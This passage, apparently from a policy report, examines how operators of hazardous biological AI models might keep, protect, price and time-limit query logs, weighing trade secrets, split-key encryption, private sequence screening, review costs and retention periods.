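Congress has gone further to protect people who take part in health research. In any legal proceeding, scientists with federal funding generally may not reveal identifiable, sensitive information about participants without their consent. A law that required logging for hazardous models could include a similar shield, with an exception for biosecurity investigations. Investigators of other crimes would lose access to the logs. The shield's strength would depend on how narrowly Congress wrote the exception, since a prosecutor could describe many cases as biosecurity investigations.

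### Trade secrets

A company's objection to query logging is usually commercial. A protein sequence can be a trade secret, and so can a *drug target*, the molecule in the body that a drug is meant to act on. A competitor who learned only the target would know which disease the company hoped to treat and roughly how. Failed designs are valuable too, because a competitor could learn from them what not to try.

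American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Before a company's scientists send anything to a hosted model, its lawyers will therefore want to know who can read the query logs. Metadata may also worry them, because an outsider who saw the firm's use of an antibody-design model triple in a month could guess that a project is going well.

The provider that reads a customer's query log may also be the customer's competitor. Google DeepMind and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, for example, are both owned by Alphabet. A contract can forbid the provider to pass on what it sees, but the customer cannot easily check whether it complies. OpenAI does not train its models on enterprise customers' data by default, which removes one way a secret could leak, but that policy does not specify which employees may open a logged session for a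 safety review.

### Zero data retention

For a company with trade secrets, the simplest protection is zero data retention, because nobody can steal, subpoena or misread prompts and outputs that the provider never stored. The 2025 preservation order did not cover API customers with zero-retention agreements.

The arrangement conflicts with retrospective review. The operator can act if software recognizes a dangerous request while the model is answering it, but nobody can go back and examine a request the software missed. The operator can't run next year's better detector over this year's designs, compare a user's last fifty sessions with her declared project, or answer police questions after an attack. Software that monitors behavior over time would have only counts and dates to analyze.

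Real-time blocking therefore matters more for customers with zero data retention. But operators may switch it off for biology customers in particular, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. If an approved organization also had zero data retention, few safeguards would remain beyond the vetting and whatever the software flagged at the time.

OpenAI's help page for GPT-Rosalind does not offer zero data retention automatically, and it does not state whether OpenAI would grant it for its most capable biology model. Applicants review the available data-handling options when they apply, and the data terms for enterprise customers do not automatically apply to the academic plan. OpenAI tells institutions to confirm their requirements before they add research data.

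IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises life sciences companies, warns that a provider's safety policy can narrow a promise of zero data retention after the customer has signed. It also describes an intermediate arrangement, called Eyes Off, for OpenAI customers that handle patient data. OpenAI may retain the content, but no person may review it unless the law requires it.

| Arrangement | What the operator keeps | What it can do later |
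|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | Prompts and outputs | Read sessions; rerun better detectors |
| Retention without human review | Possibly prompts and outputs | Read them only if the law requires it |
| Zero data retention | Account and billing records, perhaps flags | Question the customer |

Another compromise would be to store only the sessions that software flags. In the earlier example of a million sessions, five of them malicious, the operator would keep about 10,000 legitimate sessions and an average of 4.5 malicious ones, and delete the other 990,000. This would greatly benefit privacy, but if an attack happened, it would probably come from a session that the software had missed, because the operator would have had a chance to act on the others. Investigators would also lack a suspect's earlier, unflagged sessions, which might show whether a flagged request was a mistake or the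 end of a long project.

The operator could refuse to offer zero data retention for its riskiest models. Drug companies might accept this if the model was much better than anything they could download. If it wasn't, they could run a downloaded model on their own computers, and the operator would have no log of their queries.

### Logs that stay closed until someone needs them

Zero data retention is an extreme remedy because it leaves legitimate investigators, as well as competitors, with no record to read. Several alternatives keep the record but make it harder to access.

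#### Logs held by the customer

The customer could store the full log on its own computers and open the relevant part when somebody shows cause, such as a flag, a suspicious DNA order or a court order. Laboratories already keep their own records in this way under the select agent rules, and inspectors come to read them. The model's operator would keep only the metadata and a hash of each entry, so that it could detect changes to any entries the customer later produced.

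The history file in NTI's Biodesign Metadata Exchange shows what such a log could contain, although NTI designed the file to be sent to a synthesis company, not kept in-house. NTI lists information that a sequence alone doesn't reveal, including who has had permission to edit the design, who was meant to receive it, and who has accepted or rejected it. An investigator would want to know if another company had already rejected a design. But the same entries could expose a drug company's partners and suppliers, which is a good reason to withhold them until someone shows cause for access.

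Investigators lose the element of surprise because they have to ask the suspect's employer for the logs. They may also lose evidence, because if the customer has deleted a log entry, the operator's hash proves that the entry existed but not what it contained.

Investigators also can't search across customers if each customer holds its own log. In the earlier example, investigators with an unusual protein searched one operator's log and narrowed 10,000 accounts to 12. With separate logs, they would have to persuade every customer to run the search. The 12 accounts might belong to 12 companies in several countries, and an institution with something to hide could report that it had found nothing.

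Holding the log could make confidentiality worse for a state university, because its copy might fall under the state's public-records law. The university might prefer to leave the log with the operator and protect it another way.

#### Splitting the key

The operator could instead store the log in encrypted form and divide the key between two parties, so that neither can read it alone. The simplest method uses a random number. Suppose the key is 1011, written in binary digits:

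1. The operator generates a random number of the same length, such as 0110. This is the first share.
2. It compares the key with the first share digit by digit, and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 1101, is the second share.
3. To recover the key, the two parties compare their shares in the same way. Comparing 0110 with 1101 gives 1011.

Neither share alone reveals anything about the key, because each could be combined with some other share to produce any possible key. A real key would have 128 digits or more. The operator would destroy the original key after splitting it, keep one share, and give the other to a university, an industry body or a court. If each session had its own key, the two parties could open Lindqvist's session of 14 September without exposing anyone else's.

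In 1993, the US government proposed a split-key scheme for telephones called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls while two federal agencies each held one share of every chip's key. Privacy groups opposed it, few people bought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the part that let the government decrypt calls. People distrusted the scheme partly because both keyholders belonged to the same government. A drug company would probably trust a split-key scheme for its query logs more if it could choose the second keyholder or hold the second share itself.

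Investigations take longer because two parties must agree that there is a good reason to open the record. If that takes three working days, a user who runs one session a day gets three more sessions. Either party can also block an investigation by refusing or by losing its share of the key. Splitting the key into three shares and requiring any two would protect against the loss of one, but would make it easier for two parties to collude.

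This arrangement hinders routine review more, because software can't search old sessions for a pattern unless the other keyholder unlocks them in bulk, which would defeat the purpose of having a second keyholder. The operator would therefore have to run its detectors before encrypting each session and leave flagged sessions readable for its reviewers. It could still recover the unflagged sessions after an attack, unlike an operator that stores only flagged ones.

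Split keys don't hide a sequence from the operator while the model is processing it, because an ordinary hosted model needs the sequence in readable form. A dishonest operator could so keep a second copy. A court with authority over both keyholders could also order them to combine their shares.

#### Logging who reads the log

The cheapest remedy is to record, every time someone opens a logged session, who opened it, when, and for what stated reason. Hospitals already do this with patient records. The customer would receive the list, perhaps monthly.

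Showing customers when a provider's employees read their data should work better than sending users receipts for their own requests, which a malicious user has no reason to check. A drug company would have a strong incentive to complain if an employee read its antibody designs without a flag to explain the access.

Giving customers a list of their opened sessions would take little from investigators except secrecy. If the list reached the customer at once, a suspect could learn that somebody had opened his sessions and destroy other evidence. The operator could delay the entry for, say, 90 days in cases that a senior person had approved. The list should probably go to the institution rather than to each scientist, at least for routine openings. Otherwise a virologist whose work was flagged every month would be reminded each time that someone was reading her questions, which might deter her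 more than the log itself.

An access record can't stop anyone who is entitled to read the log or has a court order. It also misses an administrator who copies the underlying database instead of opening sessions the usual way, unless the files are encrypted.

#### Comparing sequences without revealing them

Sometimes an operator needs to know only whether a design is on a list of known hazards. SecureDNA, a system for screening orders at DNA synthesizers, uses cryptography to check this while keeping both the order and the list secret. The order may be a trade secret, and the list would be useful to someone looking for dangerous sequences.

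The method starts by cutting the ordered sequence into short pieces and turning each piece into a number. In the simplified example below, the number is 2, the system's secret key is 5, and the synthesizer has picked 3 at random to disguise the number.

1. The synthesizer raises 2 to the power of 3 and sends the result, 8. The receiver doesn't know the disguise, so it can't tell which piece of DNA the 8 stands for.
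2. The key servers raise 8 to the power of 5 and return 32,768. In the real system, several servers each hold a share of the key, so that none of them has all of it.
3. The synthesizer removes its disguise by taking the cube root, which gives 32.
4. The hazard database contains only numbers that have gone through the same key. If it contains 32, which is 2 to the power of 5, the piece is on the list.

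In general, the synthesizer removes r from (hʳ)ᵏ to get hᵏ. Anyone could undo this arithmetic with such small numbers. Real systems use a different kind of arithmetic and far larger numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation.

The cryptography is only one part of such a system. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA in December 2025, partly by reading its source code (*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, 2025). They did not break the cryptography, but their main finding was that a step meant to let both sides verify each other's identity worked in only one direction, which under certain conditions weakened the protection of the hazard list. They also found a weakness in how the system protects the database's responses from alteration, although SecureDNA's software did not allow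 the situation in which it would matter. The developers adopted the team's replacement for the faulty identity check in version 1.1.0.

The main finding concerned the secrecy of the list more than that of customers' orders, so it gives drug companies little reason to avoid the system. But it suggests that an operator should commission an outside analysis before promising customers that nobody can see their sequences.

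The operator of a hosted biological model would still see users' designs, but could use SecureDNA's method to check them against someone else's hazard list without showing them to the list's owner. SecureDNA can also handle exemptions, so a similar check could let an approved vaccine laboratory work on listed material without having to justify the work each time.

Investigators would have little more than the result of the check, which shows only whether a design matched the list, and the list can't include hazards that nobody has thought of. If someone added a new toxin to the list next year, nobody could test old designs against it unless the customer had kept them. The result also doesn't show why the user wanted the design, which a reviewer would need to know to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone with the same sequence and no legitimate reason to have it.

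The method may be most useful where no query log exists. A drug company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could check each design this way and keep signed proof of the results. Its competitors would learn nothing, and an inspector could at least confirm that none of the designs the company chose to submit matched the list on a given date.

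## The cost of keeping and reading logs

Splitting keys, commissioning outside checks and telling customers which people opened their sessions all add to the cost of a query log. An operator pays for storage, security, review and administration. *Storage* is disk space. *Security* is protecting the log from thieves and dishonest staff. *Review* is the time people spend reading flagged sessions. *Administration* is the remaining paperwork, such as verifying users, negotiating agreements and answering requests for records.

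### Storage and review

If a hosted model handled a million sessions a year and the average session took up 200 kilobytes, a reasonable size for text, the log would grow by 200 gigabytes a year. The 1,200 enzyme sequences in Ana Lindqvist's invented session would take up about 325 kilobytes, at one byte per letter.

Structure files are much larger because they list the coordinates of every atom. One file for a protein the size of Lindqvist's enzyme takes up very roughly 170 kilobytes, so a session that returned 300 structures would need about 50 megabytes. A million such sessions a year would need about 50 terabytes.

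If the operator deletes each session after three years, the log levels off at 600 gigabytes for text or 150 terabytes for structures. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates that come to about 2 cents per gigabyte per month for standard storage and about 0.12 cents for archive storage, which is meant for rarely opened data.

| Type of session | Size of a three-year log | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
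|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 200 kilobytes | 600 gigabytes | $144 | $9 |
| Structures, 50 megabytes | 150 terabytes | $36,000 | $2,160 |

Archive storage is a poor fit for a working log, despite its low price. *Amazon S3*, the price list for AWS's storage service, lists a charge for restoring archived files. In the cheapest storage class, customers pay for at least 180 days even if they delete a file sooner. An operator that wanted to run a new detector over old designs would have to restore all of them first.

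Checking a log for tampering is cheap by comparison. AWS charges $0.004 per gigabyte to recompute the hashes of stored files, or about $600 for one pass over the 150 terabytes. Sending an outside auditor a full copy would cost more, about $13,500 at the $0.09 per gigabyte in one of AWS's examples.

Review costs far more than storage. The detector in the earlier example would raise about 10,000 alarms a year. At 30 minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours to read, which is nearly a year's full-time work for three people. Assuming a reviewer who understands protein design costs $75 an hour including overheads, review would cost $375,000 a year. That is about ten times the standard price of storing the structures and 2,600 times the price of storing the text. The exact wage hardly matters, because review would cost as little as storing the structures only if reviewers worked for $7.20 an hour,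 less than the US federal minimum wage.

Even 5,000 hours is probably too low. In half an hour, a reviewer can compare a session with the user's declared project, but can't call the user's university and wait for an answer. If 500 alarms remained after the first reading, spending a working day on each would add 4,000 hours and bring the total cost to $675,000.

An operator that wants to save money should therefore start by reducing false alarms. Halving them would save $187,500 on first readings alone, enough to store the predicted structures for more than five years. Deleting content to save disk space could cost more than it saves. Storing the structures costs $36,000 a year, but if seeing them let a reviewer close each case four minutes sooner, the operator would save $50,000 a year in reviewers' time. The possibility that content is dangerous is a better reason to delete it than the cost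 of storage.

### The log as a second hazardous holding

A full-content log of a hazardous model contains the designs themselves. It gathers the riskiest outputs of every user in one place, including those of vaccine researchers who had good reasons to request them. This makes it different from a laboratory's pathogen inventory, which nobody can use to grow a pathogen.

For some thieves, the log would be more useful than the model. Someone who steals the weights still needs computers to run them and enough knowledge to request something useful, whereas the log already contains finished designs that experts requested. Its flags and reviewers' decisions would also show a thief which sessions looked most dangerous, and what the monitoring software detects and misses.

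A case study in Carter and Butchello's managed access framework is a close precedent. A small international organization had built a tool to test how well DNA-order screening recognizes AI-designed sequences. The organization considered both the tool and its stored results risky, because the results included toxin-related sequences and a record of where screening had failed. It planned to have users sign different agreements depending on which of these materials they wanted.

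A large log could also help someone rebuild the model, because a developer can train a new model to imitate an old one from enough examples of its inputs and outputs. It is uncertain how well this would work for a specialist biological model, but training data matters a great deal. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, cites the protein model ESM3, which did substantially worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left out viral proteins. A log with many predictions about viruses might supply some of what such a model lacks.

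The log therefore needs protection at least as strong as the weights, and it is harder to protect. Weights can sit on a few servers that hardly anyone opens, but a log grows every minute, and reviewers have to read it, detectors have to search it and the operator has to back it up. Each backup guards against loss but is another copy that could be stolen. The Federal Select Agent Program asks laboratories to keep their records safe from loss and alteration, and for a query log, preventing unauthorized reading is just as important.

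Longer retention increases the danger in two ways. If the chance of a break-in is q in any year, the chance that a thief gets a particular session before the operator deletes it after T years is

1 − (1 − q)^T

If q is 2 percent, a figure invented for illustration, this probability is 1 percent for a session kept for six months, 6 percent for three years and 15 percent for eight years. Keeping sessions longer also increases the number that one break-in would expose, from half a million under the six-month rule to eight million under the eight-year rule.

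An operator can reduce q by storing old sessions offline, encrypted with a key kept elsewhere. Investigators could still read them after an attack, but the operator would have to fetch them by hand before searching them. Only deletion gives complete protection, including against lawyers who demand stored logs in unrelated lawsuits.

### How long to keep a log

No law sets a retention period specifically for the query logs of biological models. The closest rules set periods ranging from six months to eight years, and each seems to have a different purpose.

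| Record | Minimum period | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | 6 months | Tracing faults while limiting the storage of personal data |
| Select agent records in the US | 3 years | Covering the life of a laboratory's certificate |
| DNA synthesis orders under US policy | 8 years | Supporting criminal investigations |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs these systems generate automatically for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. Legislators postponed this duty to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It would not apply to most biological models anyway, because the Act excludes systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, and protein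 design is not among the listed areas. Six months may be long enough to investigate why a hiring program rejected an applicant, since the applicant will probably complain soon afterwards.

The three-year retention period for select agent records matches the maximum length of a certificate, so an inspector who visits before a renewal can check everything the laboratory did under the expiring certificate. The Federal Select Agent Program allows laboratories to keep records longer.

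#### The new rule for DNA orders

The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) gave DNA synthesis companies baseline standards for screening and record-keeping. In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework.

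The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy appeared on 5 November 2026, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must keep records for at least eight years, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

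The eight-year period probably comes from criminal law. American prosecutors have eight years to bring charges for many terrorism offenses, but there is no time limit if the offense killed someone or put lives at risk. A biological attack would very likely have no time limit, so prosecutors could still bring a case after the suppliers had deleted their records.

Designs often go from a model to a DNA synthesis company, which is a practical argument for keeping query logs and synthesis order records for the same length of time. Someone investigating a six-year-old DNA order would want to know which model produced the sequence and what the user had told the model's operator.

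#### How long a weapons project might take

A log can help investigators only if the operator still has it when they ask. The retention period therefore has to be longer than

b + a

where b is the time between the query and the attack, and a is the time between the attack and the moment somebody tells the operator to stop deleting.

Too few cases exist to estimate b with any confidence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo in 1993, although the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines. If the US Justice Department is right about the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins started from spores he had produced nearly four years earlier. AI might shorten such projects, but much of the work happens in the laboratory, where a model can only give advice. A log kept for six months could easily expire before such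 a project ended, and one kept for three years might too.

The second period, a, can also be long. Investigators of the anthrax letters did not trace the spores to Ivins's flask until early 2007, more than five years after the attack. If they had waited for that result before asking for records, any records kept for only three years would already have been deleted. Investigators could avoid this problem by asking every operator of a hazardous model to stop deleting logs the day after an attack, before anyone knew which model was involved. This would shorten the period to a few days, provided that somebody kept a list of the operators and that people recognized the outbreak as deliberate, but an unusual outbreak can look natural for months.

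Someone who knows the retention period could also wait for it to pass before using a design file, because the file stays usable. No affordable period prevents this entirely, but he would have to keep the file hidden for years, and screening software might improve enough in that time to recognize the design.

These considerations favor keeping logs for at least three years, and preferably eight, but the danger of theft favors keeping them for only months. This conflict is much milder for metadata and hashes than for designs, so an operator might reasonably keep the two kinds of data for different periods.

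### Who bears the burden

Storage and review costs grow with use. A small design model that handles 20,000 sessions a year, a fiftieth of the earlier number, would need a fiftieth of the disk space and raise a fiftieth of the alarms. Security and administration costs do not fall in proportion. If an operator needs one specialist at $150,000 a year to protect the log and manage its agreements, that costs 15 cents a session for the large model and $7.50 for the small one. The models that need the strictest logging will often have few sessions, because managed access keeps their user numbers low.

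#### Academic developers

University groups build many biological models, but few of these groups employ anyone who could run a log. Carter and Butchello found that academic developers often lack funding for managed access and work at institutions without the staff or infrastructure for it. Even a simple registration page may be hard to maintain where staff turnover is high. A doctoral student who builds a model might be its only administrator, and after she graduates there may be nobody to respond to its alerts. By contrast, interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to host even very large models.

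Academics also have little to gain from the work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, reports that these committees took years to value openly released software and that most still wouldn't count a managed release as a meaningful contribution. Most scientific journals and many funders also require authors to make their tools openly available, according to Carter and Butchello.

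An academic who publishes a model's weights meets the journal's requirements, pays no hosting fees and has no log to protect. A logging rule that applied only to hosted models would make publishing the weights more attractive and would probably lead to fewer logs. A rule that makes hosting expensive therefore has to restrict the release of hazardous weights as well, or come with enough funding to make hosting the easier option.

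#### Small companies and nonprofits

Small organizations in Carter and Butchello's case studies complained mainly of hosting and legal fees. One foundation that shares biological datasets spent a lot of time and money on licensing because its contributors wanted different terms, and it also worried about legal liability. A company that logs queries would have similar trouble if one customer demanded deletion after 30 days and another wanted three years of records for its own auditors.

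Competition also discourages spending on safeguards. The new DNA policy acknowledges that responsible synthesis companies have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, and NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for them. A small model company that employed people to review logs would face the same problem if a rival offered a similar model without reviewers.

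#### The institutions that vouch for users

Some proposals save the operator money by giving the work to others. Feldman and colleagues argue that universities and companies could start "Know Your Scientist" checks immediately with their existing infrastructure. That infrastructure consists largely of people such as biosafety officers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the new US policy on synthetic DNA alone to give these officers an enormous amount of extra work, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). An officer who also had to vouch for every model user and explain every flag might start approving requests without reading them.

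Institutions have little capacity for such work, as RAND warned, and the penalties in the DNA policy make weak administration risky. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which could lose federal funding for up to five years. A large university can afford a compliance office to prevent that, but a small college may decide to avoid the regulated work.

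#### Researchers in poorer countries

Scientists in poorer countries may have the most to gain from hosted models, but they would also suffer most if operators raised fees to cover the cost of logging. A subscription that a drug company can easily afford could exceed a small laboratory's annual budget. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project therefore stressed that all legitimate users should have free or low-cost access.

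Review may also take longer for these users, because an American reviewer may need days to confirm the work of an unfamiliar institute. One interviewee wanted people rather than automated checks to make such judgments. This is fairer, but it adds to the most expensive part of the system, and an operator under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to refuse these applicants rather than review them.

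### Ways to share the cost

#### Pooled hosting

Several developers could put their models on one platform with a single security team and a single group of reviewers. Suppose ten small models each handle 20,000 sessions a year. Each model produces about 100 hours of first readings, too little to justify hiring an expert, but all ten produce 1,000 hours, a little over half a full-time job. The hypothetical $150,000 specialist would cost 75 cents a session instead of $7.50. Reviewers could also notice when someone had spread a project across several of the models.

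Despite these savings, Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected platforms to be expensive to set up and maintain, since someone must pay for computing, write the interfaces, update the software and help users. Platforms built around an existing community may be cheaper to run because the operator already knows much of what it needs to know about users from their membership. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a shared platform for its own biological models.

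Winning users' trust may be harder than finding the money. If a US government laboratory ran the platform, some foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to use it. One interviewee noted that some researchers hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their topics could bring intimidation or funding cuts. A pooled log is also a more attractive target for thieves, because one break-in could expose the users and designs of all ten models.

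Developers could instead share only the review. Many DNA synthesis companies screen their orders with outside firms' software, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding this industry in the United States. The new DNA policy will require government-verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A similar firm could read flagged sessions for several model operators, each of which would keep its own log. A thief who broke into the firm would find only the flagged sessions, though these would probably be the most dangerous ones.

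#### Support from funders

Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for new platforms where none exist. They also ask funders to support standard licensing agreements, so that small groups don't each have to pay a lawyer to write one.

Free computing would remove one reason to publish weights, but funders that want somebody to read the logs would still have to pay reviewers' salaries, even after the original project ended. A three-year grant could easily produce a model that scientists use for ten years, with records that somebody should keep for another eight.

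The DNA policy assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards and test screeners, but only "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, doubts that the money is certain, even though NIST has a great deal to do in a short time. Reviewers of query logs would face a similar risk, because a funder can cut their budget without any visible effect until something goes wrong.

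#### Tiered retention

An operator can also keep different parts of the log for different periods. One possible schedule for the model with a million large sessions a year would be:

- metadata and hashes for eight years;
- content for one year;
- the content of sessions that a reviewer escalated for eight years.

At about 1 kilobyte per session, the metadata would total 8 gigabytes after eight years and cost about $2 a year to store. Hashes would add 32 bytes per sequence, or about 38 kilobytes for a session that produces as many sequences as Lindqvist's. The content would level off at 50 terabytes, compared with 400 terabytes if the operator kept all of it for eight years. The yearly storage bill would fall from $96,000 to about $12,000, and a thief would find one year of designs instead of eight.

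Flagged cases need the longest retention because they are the most likely to matter later, but they would also do the most harm if lost or stolen. Keeping all 10,000 alarms a year for that long would mean storing many vaccine researchers' work for no good reason. If the operator returned cleared sessions to the one-year schedule, about 500 a year would remain, taking up 25 gigabytes. Eight years of those would fit on an encrypted drive in a safe.

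The weakness of this schedule is that it keeps content for only one year. If the software missed a session that led to an attack two years later, investigators would have the account, the dates and the hashes but not the design. The operator of a high-risk design model with only 20,000 sessions a year could reasonably keep all content for three years, encrypted and offline. This would take 3 terabytes of storage and cost about $720 a year at the standard rate. Doing the same for a widely used structure predictor would create a much larger collection of private research that anyone would be less likely to need.

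Tiered retention barely reduces the cost of review, which is the largest expense, because reviewers have to read each alarm once no matter how soon the operator deletes the session. Pooling review or reducing false alarms saves much more money. The main benefit of deleting early is that the operator holds less hazardous data, which matters even when storage is unlimited.
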